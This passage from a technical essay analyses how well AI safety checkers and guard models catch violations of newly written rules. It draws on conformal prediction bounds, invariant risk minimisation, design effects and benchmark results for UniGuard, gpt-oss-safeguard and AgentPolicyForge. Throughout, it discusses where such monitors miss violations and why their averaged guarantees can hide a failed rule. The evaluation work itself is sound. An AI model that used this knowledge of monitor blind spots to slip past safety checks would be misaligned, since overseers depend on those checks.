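The figure is 5% with 19 old rules and 1% with 99. With five, it is about 17%, even if each rule is tested on a million violations, because the proof requires only that the number of cases be the same for every rule. Unequal numbers are a problem because small tests produce extreme miss rates more often than large ones. With ten violations, for example, a single miss gives a rate of 10%. A team with unequal numbers can randomly remove cases from the larger sets until all the sets are the same size.

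Rules the checker was trained on don't count towards K, since the checker probably does better on them. Song and colleagues' benchmark has 28 policies, but only the twelve held-out ones would count, so K would be 12 and 1/(K + 1) would be 1/13, or about 7.7%.

The result is about measured miss rates, but it also limits the new rule's true miss rate. Suppose the worst of 19 old rules had 6 misses in 300, for which the exact binomial bound is 3.9%. If the new rule's true miss rate were above 3.9%, a test on 300 violations would find more than 6 misses at least 95% of the time. The new rule would then have more misses than any old rule, which happens with probability at most 5%. The true miss rate therefore exceeds the bound with probability at most 5%/95%, or 5.3%, and the team can know this without testing the new rule. That probability is over fresh draws of all twenty rules. Testing more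 cases per rule can lower the bound but doesn't change the 5.3%. If the worst rule had 60 misses in 3,000, for example, the bound would be 2.5% instead of 3.9%.

### What learning theory bounds

The record argument takes the checker as given. Researchers who study learning from many tasks ask how well a model can be expected to do on the next task after training on many earlier ones. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2011, first published in 2000) studied a learner that receives n tasks with m labelled cases each and uses them to choose a class of models, such as all the classifiers that use a certain set of features. For a new task, the learner only has to search within that class.

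Baxter's theorem compares two averages. One is the lowest error that the chosen class can reach on a new task, averaged over all tasks in Q. The other is the lowest measured error on each training task, averaged over the n tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the first exceeds the second by at most ε for every class the learner might choose, provided that

n ≥ (256/ε²) · ln(8C/δ) and m ≥ 64/ε²

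where C measures how many substantially different classes are on offer. (A further condition on m depends on how rich the classes are.) With ε and δ both at 5% and only one class to choose from, the theorem asks for about 520,000 rules with at least 25,600 cases each. No policy has that many rules. Much of the cost comes from loose constants and from covering every class at once. For a single checker that is already fixed, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, needs about 600 rules for the same margin of 5 points.

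The theorem is more useful for showing how the number of cases needed changes with the number of rules, n. For classes built on shared features, the number of cases needed per rule is proportional to a + b/n, where a is what a rule would need if the right features were already known and b reflects the difficulty of finding them. Adding rules reduces b/n but doesn't change a. Baxter's bound also concerns the best model in the class, and the team needs labelled cases of the new rule to find that model.

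Domain generalization drops this last requirement. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, the long version of a conference paper from 2011, assume that the new task comes with unlabelled cases only. Their example is sorting blood cells, where laboratories have expert labels for many past patients and none for the next one. The classifier takes the whole unlabelled sample as an input along with the cell it has to classify, so it can adjust to the patient. With N training tasks of n cases each, its average error on new tasks differs from its training error by at most a multiple of

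√( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + 1/√N + √( ln(1/δ) / N )

under the most favourable of their smoothness conditions. More cases per task shrink only the first term. With 20 rules, the second term is 22% before any constants, however many cases there are, and halving it takes 80 rules. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the method's average error approaches the best possible one as both numbers grow.

Their approach works best if the labels can be inferred from the unlabelled cases. On the health website, that requires pairing each image with the rule's text, because the images alone aren't enough. Even then, the labels can be inferred only as far as the text determines them.

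### One threshold for the next rule

Most teams want a threshold with a stated miss rate. Running split conformal prediction on the pooled violations of all old rules does not guarantee that rate for the next rule, because the pooled violations are not exchangeable with a violation of the next rule. Violations of the same rule tend to get similar scores.

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, remedy this by keeping one randomly chosen violation of each rule and discarding the rest. The K remaining scores are exchangeable with the score of a violation of the new rule, so the usual proof applies with K in place of n. The threshold exists only if α(K + 1) is at least 1, so a 5% miss rate again requires at least 19 rules.

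Discarding most of the data makes the threshold depend heavily on which violations happen to be kept. Lee and colleagues' hierarchical conformal prediction uses every violation. It gives each of the K old rules a weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among that rule's violations. The new rule gets the same weight, which is treated as lying below every calibration score, and the threshold is then computed from the weights as it is with density ratios. With 39 old rules and α at 5%, the new rule takes up 2.5%, leaving 2.5% for old violations below the threshold. The probability of missing a violation of the new rule is at most α and, if no two scores are equal, at least α − 2/(K + 1). With 99 old rules, the same α and no equal scores, this probability is between 3% and 5%.

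Dunn and colleagues showed that leaving out the new rule's share gives a method that is valid in the limit of many rules, but it is not valid with few. Lee and colleagues proved that this shortcut is equivalent to running their own method at an error level of α + (1 − α)/(K + 1), where α is the target error and K is the number of rules. For 19 rules and a target of 5%, that level is 9.75%. In their simulation with ten calibration groups and a target error of 20%, the shortcut erred 23.4% of the time and the full method 14.5%. With 50 groups, the figures were 20.5% and 18.7%.

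### Borrowing strength for a few new cases

Hierarchical conformal prediction can't use labelled violations of the new rule even if the team has some. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, extended it to do so. The difficulty is that the old rules have complete sets of violations while the new one has only a handful, so the rules are no longer interchangeable. Applied to a checker, their solution would run as follows:

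1. Select the old rules that have more violations than the new one.
2. Pick one of them at random as a donor. Treat the new rule as if it were going to have as many violations as the donor, and remove the donor from calibration.
3. Use half of the new rule's violations to adapt the scores to that rule. Do the same for each remaining old rule, with equally many of its violations.
4. Compute the threshold as before, but place only the unobserved part of the new rule's share below every calibration score.

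Mallick and colleagues tested the method on predicting numbers, where a better method gives narrower intervals. In a simulation with ten calibration groups and a target error of 5%, the original method returned infinitely wide intervals because the new group's share, 1/11 or 9.1%, exceeded the target. The extended method gave finite intervals once it had 14 cases from the new group. In a test on the incomes of recent immigrants in different parts of California, where the target error was 10%, using 20 local cases cut the average width from about $531,000 to $175,000.

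For a checker, the hierarchical method would only slightly reduce the number of labels needed. Nineteen violations of the new rule are enough to set an ordinary 5% threshold, and that guarantee applies to the new rule itself, while the hierarchical guarantee still holds only on average over rules. The main benefit would have to come from the adapted scores, which might allow a higher threshold and fewer false alarms. The method also assumes that the number of cases in a group is unrelated to how the group behaves. A team breaks this assumption if it collects more violations of the rules that are difficult for its checker.

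Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, go further and learn the threshold from other tasks. They use one group of old tasks to train a scoring model and a second model that predicts the right threshold from a few labelled examples. They use a separate group of old tasks to measure how far these predictions tend to be off, and correct for that. They tested the method on recognising new kinds of object in images and new kinds of relation in text, with ten possible labels and 16 examples of each. The table gives the average number of labels in a prediction set.

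| Task | Target accuracy | Conformal prediction on the new task alone | With learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 95% | 10.00 | 3.80 |
| Images | 90% | 4.22 | 2.85 |
| Text | 95% | 10.00 | 1.65 |
| Text | 90% | 1.84 | 1.39 |

With 16 examples, ordinary conformal prediction can't guarantee an error rate below 1/17, or 5.9%, so at the 95% level it had to return all ten labels. The gains are large, and accuracy stayed on target. But in every trial the calibration tasks and the new task came from the same pool, so exchangeability held by design.

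### A low average can hide a failed rule

The guarantees from Baxter, Blanchard and colleagues, hierarchical conformal prediction and the learned thresholds are all averages over rules. Suppose a checker catches every violation of 24 rules and misses half the violations of a 25th. Its average miss rate is 50%/25, or 2%. A team could truthfully advertise the 2% even if the 25th rule were the one against sexual images of children. Similarly, in hierarchical conformal prediction with 39 old rules and α at 5%, a valid threshold can let through every violation of one of those rules.

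Markov's inequality limits how many rules can have a miss rate far above the average. If the average miss rate is α, at most 1/c of the rules can have a miss rate of cα or more. An average of 2% therefore allows up to 4% of rules, or one in 25, to have a miss rate of 50% or more. Baxter uses the same inequality to limit how often a new task turns out badly.

Lee and colleagues also have a stronger method for repeated measurements of the same thing, and several violations of one rule count as repeated measurements. The method takes the higher score in every pair of violations of the same rule and sets the threshold so that this score falls below it with probability at most α². A rule with miss rate p misses both violations in a pair with probability p², so the average of p² over rules is at most α². At α = 5%, this limits the probability that the next rule has a miss rate above 50% to 1%,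 compared with 10% under the ordinary average guarantee. The method requires 1/(K + 1) to be at most α², so at α = 5% it needs at least 399 rules.

The record argument takes the highest miss rate among the old rules as its limit, rather than the average. If the checker missed half the violations of the worst old rule, we can conclude only that the checker is unlikely to miss more than half the violations of the new one.

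A guarantee for one particular new rule requires labelled examples of that rule. Fisch and colleagues learn thresholds that approach this guarantee as the number of examples grows, provided the threshold predictor converges to the right value. They add that ordinary conformal prediction also works once there are enough examples.

### How many independent cases is a dataset worth?

A checker's published error rate may rest on tens of thousands of cases but only a few rules. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, the design effect. If there are m cases under each rule, the variance of the average error is

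1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be with equally many independent cases. Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in errors that comes from differences between rules. If the checker has the same error rate on every rule, ρ is 0 and nothing is lost. If it gets some rules entirely right and the others entirely wrong, ρ is 1 and each rule counts as a single case.

For the checker with 25 rules, the miss rates have a variance of 0.0096 across rules and single misses have a variance of 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196, so ρ, the ratio of the two, is 0.49. With 400 violations of each rule, the design effect is about 196, so the 10,000 violations carry about as much information as 51 independent ones. The 95% upper bound on the average miss rate would be 2.2% if all 10,000 violations were independent and 200 were missed, but it is about 9% for one miss in 51. The 9% is rough, because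 the design effect corrects the variance and not the whole distribution, but it is much closer to what the team knows about the average over future rules.

It also matters how the team spends its labels. With a budget of 10,000 cases and a milder correlation of 0.1, the dataset is worth:

| Rules | Cases per rule | Design effect | Equivalent independent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100.9 | 99 |
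| 20 | 500 | 50.9 | 196 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.9 | 917 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.9 | 5,263 |

With 20 rules, adding more cases can't raise the equivalent number of independent cases above 20/0.1, or 200. A team that wants to know how its checker will do on a new rule should therefore write more test rules before it labels more cases under the old ones.

### Which rules come from the same source?

Everything so far depends on the new rule being exchangeable with the old ones. Mallick and colleagues state the condition for groups in general, requiring that a group's identity not indicate whether it is the one to be predicted. Rules sometimes meet this condition by design. Suppose a platform has 100 rules in force and can label data for only 19. If it picks the 19 at random, they are exchangeable with a rule chosen at random from the other 81. A vendor that tests its checker on a random sample of its customers'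 policies has the same assurance for another customer picked at random, but not for customers who sign up later.

If a policy team has been adding a few rules a year on similar subjects in a similar style, it may be reasonable to treat the next rule as another draw from the same source. But if the next rule is on a new subject, the number of past subjects matters more than the number of past rules. Suppose 12 of the team's 20 rules are variations on nudity and the other eight cover four more subjects. Another nudity rule may closely resemble the old ones, but a rule on a sixth subject has only five earlier subjects to compare it with. The probability that it is the worst so far is then about 17%, and even this assumes that subjects are exchangeable.

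A new law doesn't fit the assumption that new rules come from the same source as old ones, because legislators choose its subject and define its terms without drawing on the platform's earlier rules. The assumption fails most clearly when a team writes a rule because the old ones weren't working. If users have found a kind of image that the checker passes, and the team writes a rule against that kind, the new rule is likely to have the highest miss rate of all. The 5% from nineteen old rules doesn't apply here, because the team chose the new rule to cover images the checker was already missing.

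A team can check its own history for signs that its rules are not exchangeable. It takes one checker and 20 rules from outside the checker's training, tests the same number of violations of each rule, and lists the miss rates in the order in which it adopted the rules. Under exchangeability, the k-th rule has a probability of at most 1/k of setting a record, meaning a higher miss rate than every earlier rule, so the 19 rules after the first should set at most about 2.6 records on average. The probability that the last three rules all set records is at most 1/18 × 1/19 × 1/20, or 1 in 6,840, so a team that sees this should conclude that its rules are getting harder for the checker. A history with no unusual run of records is weaker evidence. It can't show that the next rule will come from the same source as the others, and the people who asked for the rule are usually a better guide to that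 than the data.

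## Do methods that learn invariant features help?

A team usually can't control where its next rule comes from, but it can train its checker with an invariance method. These methods train a model to rely only on features that behave the same way in every training environment, meaning every group of cases collected under the same circumstances. For a checker, each old rule and its cases can serve as one environment. The hope is that features that worked the same way under twenty old rules will also work under the twenty-first.

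Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain the idea with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a model can do well by looking at the background but then fail on a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows in one country stand on grass and 90% in another, the difference suggests that grass is an unreliable clue. Ordinary training pools all the photographs and loses this information. A checker trained on old rules about nudity could learn a similar shortcut, that bare skin means a violation.

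### Three training objectives

Ajakan, Germain and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks*, started from the domain adaptation bound and tried to make its divergence term small. Their method, domain-adversarial training, adds a second classifier that looks at the network's internal features and guesses whether a case comes from the source or the target. The second classifier minimises its own loss, called the domain loss, while the network minimises

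label loss on source cases − κ × domain loss

where κ sets the weight of the second term. The network thus learns features that predict the label but make source and target hard to tell apart, which also lowers the proxy A-distance. The method needs unlabelled target cases. If there are none, a team can apply it to several training environments instead.

Correlation alignment (CORAL) does without the second classifier. In the version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested, it matches only the mean μ and the covariance matrix C of the features. For two environments, the objective has the form

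label loss + κ ( ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖C₁ − C₂‖² )

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, lets the distribution of the features differ between environments. It requires the relation between features and labels to stay the same. Let Φ be the part of the model that turns a case into features, w the part that turns features into a verdict, and Rₑ the average loss in environment e. IRM minimises

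Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), on condition that w is the best possible classifier on Φ in every environment e

This is hard to compute because every condition is an optimisation problem of its own. The practical version fixes w at the number 1 and minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + κ · ( derivative of Rₑ(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1 )² ]

The derivative is zero if scaling the model's output slightly up or down would not lower its loss in that environment.

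### One stable feature and one misleading one

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) analyses an example with two yes-or-no features. It could be adapted to a checker with these features: a rough match between the image and the rule's text, and bare skin. Half of all cases are violations. The rough match agrees with the correct verdict in 75% of cases under every rule. Bare skin agrees with it in 90% of cases under the first old rule and 80% under the second, but in only 10% under the new rule, which bans visible licence plates on a site full of beach photographs.

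Labels are +1 for a violation and −1 for a compliant case, and the features use the same coding. With a loss of ½(output − label)², the derivative in the IRM penalty is the average of output² minus the average of output × label. A model that outputs 0.7 times the bare-skin feature has an average output² of 0.49. Its average output × label is 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.56 under the first rule and 0.42 under the second.

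| Model | Derivative, first rule | Derivative, second rule | Accuracy on old rules | Accuracy on new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × bare skin | −0.07 | 0.07 | 85% | 10% |
| 0.5 × match with the rule | 0 | 0 | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training produces a model that relies on bare skin, because bare skin predicts the verdict more often than the match does under the old rules. The IRM penalty is zero only for the model that uses the match, so that model has the lower total loss once the penalty weight κ is above about 25. Kamath and colleagues show that, with a large enough κ, the practical version of IRM settles on the stable feature even when the model is allowed to combine both.

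Matching the distributions of features would fail here. Bare skin appears in exactly half of the cases under each of the two old rules and the new one. A network that kept only this feature would perfectly satisfy both domain-adversarial training and CORAL, with 85% accuracy on the old rules. Methods that match distributions can also penalise a stable feature, as in an example by Arjovsky and colleagues where the stable feature varies more widely in one environment than in the other.

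### Matching features when violation rates differ

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove that matching features has a price whenever the labels have different frequencies in source and target:

err_S + err_T ≥ ½ ( d_labels − d_features )²

Both distances are Jensen-Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The first measures how much the label frequencies differ between source and target, and the second measures how much the feature distributions differ. The inequality holds if the first is at least as large as the second.

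The proof compares verdicts with correct labels. The model computes its verdicts from the features, so the distance between its verdicts on source and target is at most d_features. On each side, the distance between the verdicts and the correct labels is at most the square root of the error rate. By the triangle inequality, d_labels is at most d_features + √err_S + √err_T, and rearranging gives the result.

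On the health website, 32% of images violate the old rule and 2% violate the new one, which has a medical exception. The distance between these label frequencies is 0.37, so even with perfectly matched features, the error rates under the two rules add up to at least 6.7%. For a checker that only flags or passes images, a simpler argument gives a much higher minimum. If the features have the same distribution under both rules, the checker flags the same share of images under both. The correct shares differ by 30 percentage points, so the two error rates add up to at least 30%.

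That is the same minimum as for a checker that can't see the rule. A policy-conditioned checker could have a joint error of 2% on this website, but perfect feature matching would raise it to at least 30%. The method removes information about which rule is active from the features, and the checker needs that information to apply the exception.

Equal label frequencies don't make matching safe either. In a counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, source cases lie evenly between −1 and 0 on a line, with label 1 in the right half. Target cases lie evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the left half. A model that answers 1 between −½ and 1½ is right about every case. If the features shift every source case one unit to the right and every target case one unit to the left, both groups fill the interval from 0 to 1. They match perfectly, but every point has opposite labels in source and target. Any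 model's source and target error rates on these features therefore add up to 100%, although the inequality gives a minimum of zero. Two rules about faces could produce the same situation if one requires a visible face, the other prohibits it, and half of the images show one.

Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks on three collections of digit images in which the digits occur with different frequencies. In all four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. A team without target labels could measure only the source accuracy, so it would miss the decline.

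### How many old rules does IRM need?

IRM avoids this problem because it doesn't match the distribution of features. But it has to identify misleading features from how they change between environments, and *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many environments that takes. In the paper's setup, some features have a stable relation to the label across environments, while d others have a relation that varies. If the observed data are a linear function of these features and the trained model is also linear, IRM finds the best stable model only with more than d environments. With d or fewer, some combination of misleading features looks stable and lowers the training loss, so IRM uses it.

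With two rules and two misleading features, the sum of the features can pass the IRM condition even though neither feature is stable. For example, violations of the first rule might score on average 1 for bare skin and 3 for a beach background, while violations of the second score 3 and 1. Compliant cases score equally far below zero, and the scores are equally spread out under both rules. The sum then averages 4 for violations of either rule, so it passes. It would fail if a third rule were added for which both features averaged 1, because the sum would average 2 under that rule.

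Twenty old rules can therefore eliminate at most 19 misleading dimensions. The safety classifiers that Leong tested had internal representations with 768 to 4,096 dimensions. If only 100 dimensions were misleading, a team would need 101 rules, even with unlimited cases for each rule.

Training on more rules may not be enough for a nonlinear model. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one that uses only stable features near the training environments and all features everywhere else. With 1,000 misleading dimensions and a typical choice of the construction's other parameter, it differs from the ideal model on at most about 3 in 100 trillion training cases, and its IRM penalty is also tiny. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it acts like an ordinary model on nearly every case. If the misleading features have also reversed strongly enough, its error rate is above 97%.

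The theorem proves only that this model exists, so training might never produce it. But the theorem does show that a small IRM penalty on the old rules is no evidence of stability under a distant new rule. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that the original guarantee applies only when both parts of the model are linear, so it didn't cover this situation.

### The practical penalty can accept the wrong model

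Kamath and colleagues found a failure that can occur with only two features and that more data can't fix. They changed the numbers in their example to make the stable feature the better predictor. It agrees with the correct label in 90% of cases in every environment, while the misleading feature agrees in 80% of cases in one training environment, 75% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. The table shows the models' outputs when the stable feature indicates a violation, along with their losses.

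| Training method | Output if both features point to a violation | Output if only the stable one does | Loss in the two training environments | Loss in the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM condition | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical penalty with unlimited weight | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical penalty made the model depend more on the misleading feature than ordinary training did. The penalty only checks whether scaling all outputs together would lower the loss in each environment. In this model, some outputs are too high and others too low, and the errors cancel in both environments. The model would fail the full condition, which checks each output value separately. Adding training environments doesn't change the result as long as the misleading feature agrees with the label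 in more than 72% of cases in each one.

All three models give the same verdicts when the threshold is zero, so the losses in the table reflect only differences in confidence. Those differences matter when a team sets a different threshold. Suppose the team wants a false alarm rate of 2% in the first training environment. With ordinary training or the practical penalty, the checker can then flag only cases where both features point to a violation, so it misses 28% of violations in that environment and 91% in the test environment. The model that meets the full condition can't get its false alarm rate below 10%, but its false alarm and miss rates both stay at 10% in every environment.

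The failure was milder in real networks. Kamath and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is the misleading feature. On the original version, the practical penalty clearly beat ordinary training. On a version built like the example in the table, the two did about equally well.

Sampling noise can also make IRM fail. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM succeeds and changed the percentages by at most half a point, as a finite sample might. Enforcing the practical condition exactly then selected a model that always outputs zero. A moderate κ avoids this, but they know of no principled way to choose it.

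### Corrected objectives

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, attribute the failure to IRM conditioning on the output rather than the label. IRM requires cases with the same output to have the same average label in every environment. Their method, MRI, reverses this and requires the same average output for cases with the same label. Its practical version requires the average of output × label to be equal across environments.

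This is enough to fix the example. For the model that the practical penalty selected, the average of output × label is 0.698 in the first training environment and 0.665 in the second, so MRI rejects it. For the model that meets the full IRM condition, the average is 0.64 in both. MRI's guarantee for linear problems is more general than IRM's, but it still requires more environments than misleading dimensions. It also assumes that each label is equally common in every environment. Violation rates differ greatly between rules, so a team would first have to balance its training data.

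*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes another way for a network to satisfy IRM without learning anything stable. The IRM condition compares environments only where they share feature values. If the features reveal the environment, no value occurs in two environments, so the condition is satisfied automatically.

A policy-conditioned checker can easily get zero IRM penalty while ignoring the case, because the rule's text is part of its input. Suppose that 90% of the training cases for one rule are violations and 10% for another. A model that outputs 0.8 for every case under the first rule and −0.8 for every case under the second is right 90% of the time, and its IRM penalty is exactly zero.

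Guo and colleagues add the condition that, among cases with the same label, features must have the same distribution in every environment. The model just described fails this condition because it outputs 0.8 for violations under one rule and −0.8 under the other. Matching distributions within each label also avoids the 30% minimum error on the health website, because the overall share of flagged images can now change with the rule.

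For a checker, the most useful kind of invariance is for violations of every rule to have the same distribution of scores, because a threshold calibrated on old rules would then give the same miss rate under a new one. Training can enforce this for the old rules, where the team has labels. But the team needs labelled violations of the new rule to find out whether it holds there too.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

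Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed for comparing such methods under equal conditions. It covered seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained networks on all domains but one, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for every domain, training 45,900 networks in total. Each method has settings such as κ, and they tried three ways of choosing these settings. The table gives average accuracy on the unseen domains.

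| Method | Settings chosen on the training domains | Settings chosen by leaving out one training domain at a time | Settings chosen with labels from the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

None of the eight alternatives beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, under any method of choosing settings. IRM's small lead in the last column comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where it reached 70.2% and ordinary training reached 58.5%. On the other six collections, IRM averaged 1.8 points less than ordinary training. Without labels from the test domain, IRM had little or no lead on Colored MNIST. It scored 51.8% against 52.0% for ordinary training with settings chosen on the training domains, and 36.3% against 34.2% with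 one training domain left out at a time. A team that needs labelled cases of the new rule to choose κ could use those cases to measure the checker's errors directly.

Defenders of invariance methods can reply that the benchmark had few of the shifts these methods are meant for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in six of the seven collections, the domains change what the images look like but probably not how images relate to labels. Only Colored MNIST has a misleading feature that reverses by design. On shifts where target accuracy rises with source accuracy, as in many of Miller and colleagues' tests, a method that gives up source accuracy for stability is unlikely to win. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest more realistic tests, such as medical images from different hospitals. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice.

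The reply is partly convincing, but it only explains why the gains are missing and doesn't give a team a reason to expect them for its own checker. The tests also never changed the rule, since a dog in a cartoon still counts as a dog. DomainBed dates from 2020 and used image networks that are small by current standards, so its percentages are weak evidence about large language models that read policies. Researchers are still extending IRM, for example to learning without labels in *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025).

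### What should stay the same when a rule changes?

Treating each old rule as an environment imposes the wrong invariance if the checker is given only the case, not the rule. On the health website, IRM would require images with the same features to be equally likely to be violations with and without the medical exception. The overall violation rate would then have to be the same under both rules, but it isn't. No set of features can therefore meet IRM's condition, even one that ignores the image.

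A checker that reads the rule can meet it, provided its features express whether the image violates the active rule. Such a checker should ignore some changes to a policy and respond to others:

| Change to the policy | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| The same rule in other words | Stays the same |
| Rules in a different order | Stays the same, unless the policy gives earlier rules priority |
| Rules with new numbers | Stays the same, but the checker must report the new number |
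| A list instead of a paragraph | Stays the same |
| A new exception | Changes for violations that the exception covers |
| An added "not" | Reverses |

Training data for the first four rows are easy to produce, because a team can reword or reorder a policy and keep every label. The last two rows require flip pairs or other cases labelled under the changed rule. Training only on the first four rows could do harm, because a checker that ignores the policy text satisfies all of them except the renumbering.

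The last row also shows why a more encouraging theorem doesn't help. Kamath and colleagues prove that if environments vary regularly enough with some underlying quantity, almost any two are enough to identify the features that are invariant in all the others. Their result covers the full IRM condition with finitely many possible inputs and labels. Rule texts don't vary this regularly, because a single added word can reverse every label.

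### Aligning equivalent versions of one case

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) try to make a safety checker's judgments invariant to the format of the case. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets, each containing a user's prompt and sometimes an assistant's response. A language model rewrote each case as a longer conversation, as a log of one AI agent using tools, and as a log of several agents working together. They then fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small guard model, on these versions.

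Besides the usual loss for wrong verdicts, they used a loss for miscalibrated confidence and a contrastive loss, which aligns the versions. For a version i and another version p of the same case with the same label, the contrastive loss is

−log( exp(zᵢ · z_p / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) )

where z is a version's feature vector, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over p and the other versions in the training batch. The loss is small if i is closer to p than to versions of other cases or versions with another label. This form would suit rules well, because it would also push apart two versions of one case whose verdicts differ under different policies. But the main training set contained no such policies.

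The table gives the model's F1 scores on three benchmarks. ATBench has agent logs in an unfamiliar format, PolicyGuardBench has agent logs that each come with a policy, and DynaBench has conversations with user-written policies.

| Model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 9.83 | 4.26 | 56.67 |
| Fine-tuned with the verdict loss only | 46.67 | 55.02 | 65.50 |
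| UniGuard, with all three losses | 66.40 | 64.78 | 74.93 |
| UniGuard with policies added to training | 66.54 | 70.26 | 75.32 |

UniGuard gained 45 points on average, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same data accounts for 32 of them. Most of the improvement therefore came from showing the model new formats, and the other two losses added 13 points. The absolute scores also need some caution, because a checker that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7 when half of the cases are violations, and F1 doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

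The calibration loss made confidence thresholds transfer better. Pham and colleagues chose a threshold on their own development data so that the model would decide at least 80% of cases and abstain on the rest. On the three benchmarks, UniGuard then decided 73% to 78% of cases. Without the calibration loss, it decided only 34% to 42% with a threshold chosen the same way.

The last row of the table comes closest to testing transfer to new rules. The added policies came from PolicyGuardBench's own training set, and the score rose by 5.48 points on that benchmark and by 0.14 and 0.39 on the other two benchmarks. Pham and colleagues attribute the large gain to the training and test policies covering the same safety domain. PolicyGuard-4B, a larger checker built to detect policy violations in agent logs, scored 87.59 on PolicyGuardBench but only 7.05 on ATBench. Pham and colleagues say they don't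 claim robustness to entirely new policies.

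## How much accuracy do current checkers lose on unfamiliar rules?

OpenAI says that reasoning helps its gpt-oss-safeguard checkers generalise to newly written policies, whereas Pham and colleagues don't claim that their checker can handle entirely new ones. The two open-weight OpenAI checkers, with 120 and 20 billion parameters, read a policy and reason about it before they give a verdict. The claim is plausible because of how OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind them. OpenAI gave a model policies and content to label and rewarded it for matching human experts' judgments, so the model practised applying written policies.

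OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives these scores:

| Model | Right under all policies at once | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before the extra training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

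The first column of scores comes from a test that gave the checker several policies with each text and counted its answer only if it was right under every policy. The extra training added 13.8 points on this test and less than 3 points on each public dataset. Part of this difference comes from the strict scoring. For example, if there were five policies and errors were independent, an improvement from 80% to 86% on each policy would raise the share of fully correct answers from 33% to 47%.

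None of these scores measures performance on new rules, because OpenAI doesn't report whether the test policies also occurred in training. It used its internal policies for the 2022 set and a short prompt adapted from them for ToxicChat, so the rules may well have been familiar. OpenAI also warns that the models' written reasoning can contain invented content that doesn't reflect the policy, so sensible-looking reasoning doesn't prove that a verdict followed the new rule.

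### New limits in familiar templates

The mildest changes reword a rule or move its limit. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested similar changes on checkers that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as a bank transfer. It filled in templates like "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]" to create rules for each of several hundred simulated applications. The templates belong to ten families, including spending caps, forbidden hours, backdated entries and access to other people's records.

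Shang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on some applications and tested it on others. They call a test application "out-of-domain" if its group never appeared in training. The table gives miss and false alarm rates per episode, which can contain several actions.

| Checker | Misses, in-domain | Misses, out-of-domain | False alarms, in-domain | False alarms, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
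| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 8.2% | 7.9% | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, not fine-tuned | 19.6% | 17.1% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 14.5% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| GPT-6-luna | 16.6% | 13.8% | 15.1% | 19.1% |

The fine-tuned checker lost no accuracy on the out-of-domain applications. But both tests use the same ten families and the same templates, so most of the new rules were old ones with different limits, fields and identifiers. Shang and colleagues state that the results don't establish that the checker generalises to new types of policy.

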